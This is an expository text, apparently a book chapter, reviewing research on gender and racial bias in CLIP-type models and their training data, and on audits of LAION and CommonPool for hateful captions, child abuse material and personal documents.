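The usual way to compare such scores is an embedding association test. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, use a simple version. They take a set $F$ of pictures of women, a set $M$ of pictures of men and the text embedding of a word $c$, and compute

$$d(c) = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in F} \cos(x, c) - \text{mean}_{y \in M} \cos(y, c)}{\text{std}_{w \in F \cup M} \cos(w, c)}$$

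A positive value means the word lies closer to the pictures of women. Suppose the word "nurse" has similarities of 0.25 and 0.27 to two pictures of women, and 0.21 and 0.23 to two pictures of men. The means differ by 0.04 and the standard deviation of all four values is 0.022, so $d = 1.79$, close to the maximum of 2 for groups of equal size. If the similarities were 0.20 and 0.32 for the women and 0.16 and 0.28 for the men, the means would differ by the same amount, but $d$ would be only 0.63.

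A large value is not always a fault, since "mother" should lie closer to pictures of women. The results of bias tests also depend on the pictures. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) ranked 29 CLIP models by how much their accuracy in finding the right captions differed between groups of people. The gender ranking on the full test set had no significant correlation with the rankings on pictures of sport, music, walking or guitars. One model was the fourth least biased overall but the most biased on pictures with guitars. A group needed only 100 pictures to be included, so noise may explain some of these differences.

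### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

Girrbach and colleagues automatically labelled the people in LAION-400M, using about 376 million image-caption pairs they had downloaded in September 2022. An object detector, YOLO11, drew 276 million boxes around people. The researchers discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size, which left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images. When a person checked 200 images, 82.5% had correct boxes, 10% had a box around something other than a person, and 7.5% had a person without a box.

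Three multimodal language models labeled the perceived gender in a sample of 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The researchers used 100,000 of these boxes, most with unanimous labels, to turn a SigLIP encoder into a classifier. The classifier was right on 97.2% of the boxes held back for testing.

For perceived race or ethnicity, they used seven categories: Black, East Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White. They searched captions for country names and related terms, and kept a box only if all three language models agreed with the search term. The resulting classifier correctly labeled 87% of the test boxes.

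Both figures overstate accuracy, because the language models had already agreed on most of the test boxes. Agreement was rare for some groups, with the models confirming the search term for only 2.7% of candidates in the Latino category, compared with 33.5% in the Black category.

A comparison with two human annotators on 648 images is more informative. The annotators and the gender classifier never disagreed on whether someone was a man or a woman, only on whether the picture was clear enough to tell or showed both. Agreement on race was much lower. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, averaged 0.638 between the race classifier and a human and was 0.654 between the two humans. The race classifier therefore agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, but neither level of agreement is very high, particularly for the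 White, Latino and Middle Eastern categories.

Men appear in about 42% of the boxes and women in 35%. Only 17% of the images with people show both men and women. Race is unclear in more than half of the boxes. White people account for about 28%, four times the share of the next largest group, Black people. The classifier labeled White people "unclear" more often than others, so their true share is probably higher.

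None of these labels records how people describe themselves. The gender labels also leave out non-binary people, which Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge as a serious limitation.

### Crime, sentiment and topics

Girrbach and colleagues then searched the captions for 63 words related to crime, such as "thief", "terrorist" and "fraud". They compared each group's share of the matching images with its share of all images, leaving out images where the label was unclear or mixed:

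| Perceived group | Change in share when the caption has a crime word |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

The share of people labelled Middle Eastern is thus about three times as high among images with crime words as among all labelled images. If they made up 2% of all labelled images, they would make up about 6% of those with crime words.

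Captions of men and Middle Eastern people were also more negative. Among captions that a word-based sentiment program did not rate as neutral, 33% were negative for men and 21% for women. Middle Eastern people had the highest figure of any racial group, at 40%. However, a hate-speech detector gave higher scores to captions of women, and many of the high scores were for sexual content, so more positive wording does not mean that women are treated better.

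A picture whose caption contains a crime word may show a police officer, a lawyer or an actor rather than a criminal, since the list includes "arrest", "prosecution" and "suspect". The list also includes "battery", which usually refers to a power source. The training loss doesn't distinguish between these cases, so a model can learn to associate the people shown with crime in any of them.

The figure for Middle Eastern people may be too high for another reason. The race classifier learned this category from pictures whose captions named countries such as Iraq and Syria, and many of those pictures may have been news photographs of war. If it learned to treat uniforms or weapons as evidence of the category, it would label more people in violent pictures as Middle Eastern than a human would.

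The researchers also had a language model describe each person and used sparse autoencoders to find topics with high pointwise mutual information for each combination of gender and race. Basketball ranked first for Black men, while Islam, weapons and the military ranked high for Middle Eastern men. The topics for White women included beauty pageants, pregnancy and flowers. Some results are artefacts. The programming language Java appeared for Southeast Asian people because of the Indonesian island, and "curling" for Black women probably comes from descriptions of hair.

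### From co-occurrence to model bias

With these labels, Girrbach and colleagues could test whether the associations in a dataset predict those in a model trained on it. They took 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", that appear at least 100 times in the captions. For each word $c$, they found the captions whose pictures showed only women or only men, and computed the share $w(c)$ with women. They then fitted a straight line to the associations of a small CLIP model trained on LAION-400M:

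$$\hat{d}(c) = a + b\,w(c), \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_c \big(d(c) - \hat{d}(c)\big)^2}{\sum_c \big(d(c) - \bar{d}\big)^2}$$

$R^2$ is the share of the variation between words that the line accounts for. It was 0.71 with pictures of men and women from LAION-400M itself, and 0.64 and 0.57 with two other sets of pictures. Eleven other CLIP models gave similar results. The fit was worse for a second list of words, which had more adjectives and other general terms.

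They also had two early versions of Stable Diffusion generate 100 single-person images for each word, and used the share of women in place of $d(c)$. $R^2$ was 0.64 for one version and 0.63 for the other. Both versions were trained on parts of LAION-5B, so the LAION-400M counts are only a stand-in for their training data.

Girrbach and colleagues summarise these results with a linear fit that predicts 60–70% of the models' gender bias. This figure, the fit's $R^2$, measures how well the counts predict differences between words, not how much of the bias would disappear if the counts were balanced. It also doesn't show whether models exaggerate the associations in the data, because a model that doubled the strength of every association would have the same $R^2$.

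The remaining 30–40% probably has several causes, including indirect co-occurrence. If "cockpit" often appears in captions with "pilot", the model can link "cockpit" to men even when no person is visible. The order and sampling of the training data may also matter. Curved relationships explain little, since replacing the linear fit with a polynomial raised $R^2$ by only one to three points.

Part of the remainder must be measurement error, because changing the test pictures moved $R^2$ by up to 0.14 with the same model and training data. The estimates for rare words are also imprecise. With 100 usable pictures, the share of women has a standard error of up to five percentage points.

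The same analysis for race was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not White. Even for gender, the fit does not prove that these captions caused the associations. Word frequencies are similar across web datasets, so a model trained on a different dataset might fit the line nearly as well.

### Comparing 131 encoders

If training data determines a model's associations, models trained on different datasets should differ more than models of different sizes. In February 2025, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, compared 131 CLIP-type models, which covered 26 datasets and 55 architectures. They measured how closely the models associate groups with pleasantness. For an item $w$, a set $A$ of pleasant words or pictures and a set $B$ of unpleasant ones, let

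$$s(w) = \text{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

The bias between groups $X$ and $Y$ is then

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y)}{\text{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w)}$$

The tests compared European Americans with African Americans, young people with old people, and women with men. Comparisons of flowers with insects and of musical instruments with weapons served as baselines. In each comparison, people tend to associate the group named first with pleasantness, and 79% of the 3,406 results went in that direction.

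A regression then related $d$ to the dataset, architecture, number of parameters and number of training pairs. Only the dataset had a significant effect. These are the estimated increases over models trained on CC12M, for the main datasets:

| Training data | Main selection method | Increase in $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| DFN | Data filtering network | 0.61 |
| CommonPool | Safety checks, with further filters for some models | 0.40 |
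| WebLI | Varies | 0.39 |
| DataComp | CLIP score and similarity to ImageNet | 0.36 |
| OpenAI's CLIP data | Search queries with a cap | 0.35 |
| LAION | CLIP score | 0.33 |
| MetaCLIP | Word list and balancing | 0.31 |

Ghate and colleagues conclude that filters designed to improve performance make social bias worse. The figure for DFN, the most heavily filtered data, fits this conclusion, but the rest of the table shows no clear trend. For example, DataComp is filtered from CommonPool but has a slightly lower value than CommonPool.

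The regression also combines the social tests with the ones about flowers and weapons. A model that recognises flowers and weapons well will have a high $d$ on those tests, and Ghate and colleagues found that better models scored higher on them, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.82. DFN models are among the most accurate, and those trained on the small CC12M set are among the weakest. Part of DFN's 0.61 may therefore reflect better recognition rather than more prejudice.

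The social tests had no such consistent link with performance. Better models showed more racial bias when the test used only images, with a correlation of 0.35, but most other correlations for race and age were not significant. In two of the gender tests, better models associated men more with pleasantness, the opposite of the usual human pattern. The number of training pairs made no significant difference, although other researchers reported that a larger LAION dataset worsened racist classifications.

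CC12M may have the lowest bias partly because its makers replaced people's names with a general term, which removes some information about gender and ethnicity. Because this comparison uses finished models, it can't separate the effect of that choice from the effect of the dataset's small size.

### Rebalancing the data by gender

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues changed the data and retrained the models, which is a more direct test. They trained over 150 CLIP models on Google's WebLI collection, each on a billion examples. Automatic labels recorded the perceived gender and the occupation in each image and caption. An algorithm gave every pair a probability $q$ of staying in the data, chosen so that

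$$\big|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s - \pi)]\big| \le \epsilon_R \qquad \text{and} \qquad \big|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s - \pi)\,y]\big| \le \epsilon_D$$

where $s$ is 1 if the pair shows the group and 0 otherwise, $y$ does the same for an occupation, and the two limits are small. The left condition controls representation bias, and the two together control association bias. Suppose that every picture shows one man or one woman, that the target is one half, and that there are 100 male and 20 female pilots. Keeping all the women and each man with a probability of 0.2 leaves about 20 of each, which satisfies the right condition. On WebLI, the algorithm removed about 10% of the pairs.

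Both kinds of bias fell when models trained on balanced data from the start, but the timing of that data affected them differently. Representation bias depended mainly on the data used last. Switching to balanced data for the final 10% of training substantially lowered it, and switching back to the original data undid most of the benefit. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent training on balanced data, whether early or late. A short period of fine-tuning is therefore a poor way to reduce association biases such as stereotypes about occupations.

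The researchers also tried to remove indirect links by balancing gender against objects such as computers and briefcases. Compared with balancing only gender and occupation, this reduced representation bias but increased association bias. They think the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

Balancing improved classification accuracy on average but worsened retrieval, because the algorithm removed pictures of people. ImageNet contains few people, but more than 40% of the pictures in the COCO retrieval test show them. The models did not become significantly worse at telling men from women.

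In a longer run, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained SigLIP models on 10 billion examples from which a quality filter had removed poorly matched pairs. They showed each model a random picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a given occupation. The first three rows give the gap between how often it chose the man and the woman, for the occupation with the largest gap:

| Test | Original data | Balanced data |
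|---|---|---|
| Gender gap, FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| Gender gap, UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| Gender gap, MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| COCO, right caption in the top five | 86.0% | 87.1% |

This time balancing did not lower accuracy on either task. The researchers had changed the loss function, the filtering and the length of training together, so it is unclear which of these changes prevented the drop in retrieval accuracy.

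The gender gaps shrank by only 12% to 28%. On FairFace, the model chose the same gender 69% of the time before balancing and 65% after. Much of the association remained even though the algorithm was designed to remove the correlation between gender and occupation from the data. Errors in the automatic labels, conditions that the algorithm could not meet and indirect links could all contribute. The small reduction is also a reason not to read the 60–70% from LAION-400M as the share of bias that balancing would remove.

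Google has since used the balancing method in a released encoder. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, report that the large original SigLIP model chose "man" over "woman" for more than 85% of random pictures, while the SigLIP 2 model of the same size was 7.3 points away from an even split. They also changed the training objectives and added multilingual data, so balancing may not account for all of the reduction in bias. Their fairness tests do not cover occupations, where fine-tuning and balancing had worked less well.

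### Search engines and chat models

Bias in an encoder matters most where a product uses the embeddings directly, as image search does. In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (June 2025) tested for such bias using photographs of people who had stated their own gender and race, so the labels did not depend on a classifier's guess. They measured whether each photograph lay closer to 25 very positive or 25 very negative words. They then retrieved the 500 words closest to each photograph, from about 20,000, and averaged human ratings of those words' pleasantness.

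The two measures had an average correlation of 0.81. Across all 114 analyses, which included searches for images and baseline tests without social groups, the average was 0.83. Black women and Black men had the most negative associations, and Asian women the most positive. A high correlation is expected because both measures use the same similarities between the same embeddings, but it confirms that a plain search does not remove the bias. The study covered only three models, so its finding that bias carries over more strongly in larger ones is tentative.

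Building a chat model on an image encoder involves further training. In August 2025, Ramos and colleagues built ten small chat models that differed only in their CLIP encoder. They chose encoders with similar accuracy but different levels of bias, connected each to the same language model, and trained only the connecting layers. They then measured 28 correlations between the encoders' bias and the finished models' bias in answering questions about pictures and writing captions. None was statistically significant, and the strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06).

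With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The encoders also all came from one project that trained on LAION data, and comparing encoders trained on very different datasets might have shown a stronger correlation.

Ramos and colleagues suggest that training the connection to a fixed language model makes different models' image embeddings more alike. The average similarity between the embeddings rose from 0.940 to 0.994 after this training. If they are right, choosing a less biased encoder may do little to reduce bias in a chat model built this way. The finished models could still be biased to a similar degree because of the language model or the data used to connect it.

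## Audits of hateful, illegal and private content

The social associations in LAION-400M come mostly from ordinary pictures and captions. Web archives also contain material that few developers would knowingly include, such as racist abuse, images of child sexual abuse and scans of people's passports. Auditors look for this material with a combination of automatic searches and manual checks.

### How auditors search a dataset

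| Method | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | A language model scores each caption for hate or threats | Offensive images with harmless captions, coded insults, languages it did not learn |
| Image classifier | A model scores each image, usually for nudity or violence | Hateful captions beside harmless images, and subjects outside its training, such as credit cards |
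| Hash matching | A program compares a code computed from each image with the codes of known illegal images | Illegal images that nobody has reported yet |
| Hand inspection | People look at a sample | Almost anything rare |

If 1,000 images in a dataset of 5.8 billion are illegal, someone who checks 10,000 images at random has about a 0.2% chance of seeing at least one of them.

A classifier can process every pair, but its counts become unreliable when the content is rare. If a share $h$ of captions is hateful, and the classifier flags a share $r$ of those and a share $f$ of all other captions, the total share it flags is

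$$r\,h + f\,(1 - h)$$

With $h$ = 0.1%, $r$ = 80% and $f$ = 0.2%, the classifier flags 0.28% of all captions, and about seven in ten of these are false alarms.

Hash matching produces far fewer false alarms. A cryptographic hash changes completely if even one pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies of a file. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, stays nearly the same when someone resizes an image or saves it again. Auditors can use both kinds to search for illegal images without looking at them.

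### Searching LAION-400M in 2021

LAION released LAION-400M with a search page that used CLIP to find images for any words. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, typed in words such as "Asian", "aunty" and "Latina" and got images from pornographic websites, including scenes of rape. These results could have reflected CLIP's associations more than the captions. The researchers therefore searched the captions directly for three words, and checked whether the caption or web address also contained one of seven terms, including "porn", "sex", "adult" and "hot":

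| Word | Captions | Also contain one of the terms | Of those, rated unsafe or unsure by LAION's image classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Desi" (South Asian) | 34,516 | 34.1% | 21% |
| "Latina" | 37,769 | 28.2% | 62% |
| "Nun" | 16,766 | 16.4% | 41% |

The researchers take the disagreement in the last column as a sign that LAION's classifier was unreliable, but their own word list may also have contributed. If the search matched parts of words, "hot" would flag every web address that contains "photo", and "adult" could flag listings for adult-size costumes. Still, both methods flagged 18% of the pairs whose captions contain "Latina". LAION had estimated that less than 1% of images in the whole dataset were unsafe, though that figure may leave out the ones marked "unsure".

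Birhane and colleagues also found harmless images with obscene words in their captions, which an image classifier cannot catch.

### Hateful captions in two LAION datasets

Two overlapping papers from 2023 compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B, which they call LAION-2B-en. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, drew 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger one. They scored them with Pysentimiento, an open-source classifier that estimates the probability that a text is hateful, targets particular people or is aggressive. A caption counted if any of the three probabilities was above 0.5:

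| Dataset | Share flagged | 95% interval | Implied number of captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 0.298% | 0.292–0.304% | 1.2 million |
| LAION-2B | 0.344% | 0.341–0.347% | 8.0 million |

The share rose by 15%, or 46 captions in every 100,000. The papers report a more cautious figure of nearly 12%, which compares the top of the first interval with the bottom of the second.

The intervals account for sampling error but not for the classifier's mistakes. *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) prints some captions with their scores. Some describe violent pornography. But a joke about burning a man's pants scored 0.517 for aggression, and an advertisement for a T-shirt with a rude slogan scored 0.559 for targeting people, so both would count. A larger share of captions like these two could explain part of the rise.

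The researchers also checked whether filtering with LAION's image classifier would have removed the hateful text. Among LAION-2B pairs whose images the classifier rated unsafe, 6.25% had captions that were probably hateful, compared with 0.24% of the rest. These figures imply that dropping every pair rated unsafe would still leave about two thirds of the hateful captions, because so few images were rated unsafe.

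### From two datasets to a scaling law

Both papers conclude that hateful content gets worse with scale, and the second paper's title refers to "hate scaling laws". But size alone can't have caused the rise, because a random 400 million pairs from LAION-2B would have about the same share of hateful captions as the whole. In the researchers' own data, LAION-2B is split into 128 files of about 18 million pairs each, and the shares in these files cluster around the overall figure.

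LAION selected the pairs differently for the two datasets. It lowered the minimum CLIP score from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger one, which the researchers mention as a possible cause of the increase. They also suggest that LAION drew more heavily on low-quality parts of Common Crawl. Each row of LAION-2B includes its CLIP score, so recounting only the pairs that score at least 0.3 would show how much the cut-off matters. Larger datasets tend to be selected less strictly, because a developer who wants more pairs from the same archive often has to accept worse ones. A developer can still avoid the increase by keeping the selection strict or adding a text filter.

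Many curves also fit two points. For a dataset of 12.8 billion pairs, the predicted share of hateful captions is 0.60% if the share rises linearly with dataset size, 0.39% if it rises with the logarithm of size, and 0.34% if it has levelled off.

### Faces labelled as criminals

The second 2023 paper also tested models trained on the two datasets. The test images were 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, in which everyone wears the same grey T-shirt and has stated their own race and gender. Each model had to choose among eight labels: "human being", "animal", three kinds of ape, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". All three models had the same ViT-L/14 encoder:

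| Training data | ImageNet accuracy | "Human being", all faces | "Criminal", Black women | "Criminal", Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP data | 75.3% | 13.4% | 22.1% | 20.4% |
| LAION-400M | 73.9% | 18.6% | 21.2% | 14.0% |
| LAION-2B | 75.4% | 9.4% | 41.3% | 77.4% |

The model trained on more data was slightly better on ImageNet, but it labelled more than five times as many Black men as criminals. However, this compares single training runs, and the pattern did not hold for other encoders. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on 14 saved models. Several were saved from the same run, one pass through the data apart, and only three encoder designs had versions trained on both datasets. With the larger dataset, "criminal" predictions rose by an average of 37.5% for ViT-L/14 but fell by an average of 33% for the two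 smaller encoders.

More data made the result worse for one encoder and better for two, but Birhane and colleagues write that larger training datasets make racist stereotypes worse. They also acknowledge that other labels, prompts or encoders could easily reverse their results. The label "human being" is a particular problem because few people would caption a portrait with those words. A model may give the label a low score for that reason, and the only other labels are insults.

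The differences between groups are more convincing, since every face was classified using the same eight labels. One of the smaller encoders, trained on LAION-400M, labeled 66% of Black faces, 52% of Latino faces, 37% of White faces and 24% of Asian faces "criminal". Black and Latino faces had the highest rates in every model, regardless of dataset size. The high rate for Black faces is consistent with the excess of crime words in LAION-400M captions of Black people, but the high rate for Latino faces does not match the much smaller excess in captions of Latino people.

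Other evidence on scale is mixed. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) found that CLIP models trained on larger datasets judge faces more like people do, including with human prejudices. But Gadre and colleagues found that their best models gave non-human labels to at most 0.1% of faces in any group, although the training pairs came from a far larger pool than LAION-400M. On the FairFace test, however, those models classified 20.7% of Black men as women.

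### Links to child sexual abuse material

In September 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of the internet, began to search LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material, often abbreviated to CSAM. He explains how the project began in Tech Policy Press' *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. In most countries it is illegal to possess such images, so the team could not simply download the dataset and look. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined several methods:

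1. LAION's own safety scores narrowed the search to links that its classifier had rated unsafe.
2. PhotoDNA and cryptographic hashes identified known abuse images among them.
3. A search of the image embeddings found the nearest neighbours of each match, which could include images missing from the hash lists.
4. Image classifiers helped to pick out further candidates.
5. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which keeps one of the lists, checked the candidates.

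In one part of the dataset, the third step widened the search from 27 PhotoDNA matches to 2,773 candidates, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. The researchers did not view any abuse images themselves, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

They found 3,226 suspected items, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported both figures in December 2023. The true number could be higher than 1,008, because the experts could not confirm images whose links were already dead. The first step could also miss abuse images that LAION's classifier had rated safe. The 2,218 unconfirmed items may include legal images.

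LAION withdrew LAION-5B and LAION-400M on 19 December, the day before the report was published. According to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023), messages on LAION's public chat server show that its leaders had known since 2021 that such images might get into the data, and developers had been pointing out some of them in online forums since April 2023. LAION complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist only a day before the report, which delayed the removal of links that Stanford had known about for weeks or months.

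### Re-LAION-5B

LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. The Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, supplied 16.2 million hashes of known images and links, and Thiel supplied more. LAION had computed hashes of its images in early 2023, so it could compare the lists without opening any suspicious link. It removed 2,236 matches, including the 1,008 that the Stanford team had reported.

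LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound because many of the links were probably dead by then, but the bound holds only for images on the lists. New abuse images have no hash on any list, and the exact hashes LAION used cannot detect a known image that someone has resized. The Stanford team's 3,226 suspected items exceed the bound. LAION therefore has no good basis for saying that its result refutes higher estimates.

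To reduce the remaining risk, LAION also dropped 65 million pairs that had a very high unsafe score and suspicious words in the text. A stricter version of the dataset drops 176 million pairs, about 3% of the original, to remove most pornography. Deleting so many pairs also hides the few illegal links among millions of others when people with an old copy compare it with the new list to delete the difference.

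Hash lists of known images do not cover photographs that are legal but private, so somebody has to look for them. Human Rights Watch sent LAION two lists with a total of 399 links to photographs of children that might reveal personal information. LAION could confirm this for only some of them, but removed every link that matched.

### What removing links does not undo

After links are deleted from a dataset, the images stay online until the websites remove them, and copies stay on the disks of everyone who has downloaded them. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset would have illegal images unless they had taken extraordinary precautions. The Stanford Internet Observatory says open datasets are hard to recall because no central organisation hosts the images.

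Cleaning the dataset does not change models already trained on it. Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, but nobody has measured how much the abuse images affected it. The Stanford report suggests that their influence may be small compared with the model's ability to combine separately learned concepts of children and sexual activity. The report identifies a greater concern in repeated copies of the same image, which could teach a model to reproduce a particular victim.

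If the ability to combine concepts is the main problem, developers might remove all images of children instead. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, from the German information security research centre CISPA, describes a 2026 test of this idea by a team led by Ana-Maria Cretu. As a harmless substitute for abuse images, the team tried to get image generators to produce pictures of a child wearing glasses. No available detector found every child in the training data. Even when only a small share of the child images remained, a user needed just a few more attempts to get such a picture than with an unfiltered model. Fine-tuning the filtered model on pictures of children made it easier still.

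### Personal documents and faces in CommonPool

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, looked for personal information that remained in CommonPool after its safety checks and face blurring. They examined the smallest version, a random 0.1% of the dataset with 12.8 million pairs. When they downloaded it in April 2025, 21.4% of the links failed. They ran a text-recognition program on the images, searched the extracted text and the captions for names, numbers and keywords, and checked possible matches by hand because the software often flagged random digits as account numbers.

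The researchers found credit cards with security codes, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and birth certificates, some belonging to children. They did not estimate how many identity documents the full dataset contains, but they did estimate the number of résumés. A keyword search gave 3,634 images, of which 805 showed a legible résumé that was not obviously fake. For 168 of these, the researchers found a matching person online, usually on LinkedIn, with at least three details in common. Scaled up a thousandfold, this gives about 168,000 résumés of identifiable people, with a 95% interval of 136,000 to 200,000. Many of the résumés showed home addresses, dates of birth or the names of relatives.

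To test the face blurring, the team ran Amazon's Rekognition service on 100,000 random images. In 1,445 of them it found a face where CommonPool's detector had found none. A check by hand showed that 854 of these were real human faces, while the others were drawings or errors. The estimate for all 12.8 billion pairs is

$$12.8 \text{ billion} \times \left(\hat{p} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}\right), \qquad \hat{p} = \frac{854}{100{,}000}, \quad n = 100{,}000$$

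The team corrected for making several estimates at once, which corresponds to a $z$ of about 2.5 instead of the usual 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 109 million images, give or take about 9 million.

Hong and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds because they could not count faces that both detectors missed, résumés that their keywords did not cover, or people with no public profile. However, a fifth of the links no longer work, so someone who downloads the dataset now may get fewer than 109 million unblurred faces. Most of those faces are under 400 square pixels and would be hard to recognise without a caption. CommonPool also publishes the position of every detected face, so a user who switches off the blurring can use these positions to cut the faces out.

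### Is a public web page public data?

Hong and colleagues also examined whether privacy law permits this use of personal information. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers any information about an identifiable person, even if it is already online. The privacy laws of California and Oregon exempt "publicly available" information, but not everything online qualifies. Material that people post themselves qualifies only if a company has a reasonable basis to believe that they lawfully made it public.

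The researchers argue that a program which collects billions of images cannot have such a basis. It cannot determine whether the person in a picture uploaded it, someone leaked it, or it was meant for a small group. In one case they traced a military document with a social security number to a social media account in the person's name, but the copy in CommonPool came from a different site. Deleting the original post would therefore not have removed the image from the dataset.

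This is an argument about how courts and regulators should read the law. It is strong for an image of a leaked passport but much weaker for a newspaper photograph of a politician, which the researchers accept may be exempt. The laws also differ in whom they cover. California's applies only to businesses above a certain size, so it may not cover the academics who made CommonPool, but it could cover a large company that trains on it.

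Individuals can hardly enforce their rights. Hugging Face, which hosts CommonPool's list of links, offers an opt-out tool, but people have to know they are in the dataset before they can use it. The researchers therefore want lawmakers to exclude indiscriminately scraped data from the exemption.

### Side effects of safety filters

Developers can remove much of this material before training, but how much depends heavily on the filter. DataComp's checks dropped about 19% of the downloaded pairs as unsafe, while LAION's stricter cleaned version dropped 3%. LAION had already filtered its pairs by CLIP score, so the datasets are not directly comparable, but the gap probably also reflects different definitions of unsafe content. Birhane and colleagues recommend that dataset makers publish the raw scores of several text and image classifiers and let users choose the cut-offs. For example, illustrating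 children's books requires a stricter cut-off than generating stock photos.

A safety filter can also change who appears in the data. OpenAI reported in 2022 that filtering the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2 had changed how often women appeared. This is likely when most of the sexual images in a dataset show women. If a dataset has equal numbers of pictures of men and women, and the filter removes 5% of the pictures of men and 15% of the pictures of women, the share showing women falls from 50% to about 47%. The filter may also wrongly remove harmless pictures of women, such as those taken on a beach, if it learned to associate women with pornography.

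The same trade-off applies to single words. Removing the 28% of "Latina" captions that contain sexual terms would leave the model with fewer examples of the word. If accuracy rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in pairs, it would fall by about 1.4 points. But the model would be less likely to learn that the word refers to pornography, which seems well worth the lost accuracy. Balancing the data after filtering could restore some of the word's lost frequency.

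The data used to train filters can contain the material the filters are supposed to remove. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found child abuse images in NudeNet, a dataset used to train nudity detectors. More than 250 academic works had cited or used the dataset or a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 that the centre reviewed, 13 had used the images and 29 the classifier.

### Only open datasets can be audited

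Outsiders could find these problems because LAION and the DataComp team had published their data. Nobody outside OpenAI can search the captions used to train its CLIP models, but in the face test, OpenAI's model chose "human being" even less often than the one trained on LAION-400M. The lack of similar findings about OpenAI's data or Google's WebLI is therefore no evidence that they are cleaner. Developers that publish their data risk scandal and lawsuits that they could avoid by keeping it secret. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their own audit could encourage more secrecy.

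LAION argues that openness makes datasets safer because anyone can inspect them and report mistakes. Re-LAION-5B supports this argument, because LAION needed Stanford and Human Rights Watch to find the links it removed. But publishing a dataset also spreads any harmful material in it. By the time of the privacy audit, users had downloaded DataComp's datasets more than 2.2 million times, and no correction can reach all those copies.

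Restricted access, as with Re-LAION-5B, is a compromise that lets researchers study the data without offering it to everyone. Independent auditors also need money and computers. Birhane and colleagues note that storing LAION-2B alone takes 6.2 terabytes. They consider companies' audits of their own data less credible than independent ones.

Some checks do not require publishing the dataset. A company could let a child protection organisation compare its private dataset with the hash lists and publish the number of matches. Hateful captions and personal documents are harder to check this way, because someone has to read a sample to tell a threat from a T-shirt slogan, or a real passport from a specimen.
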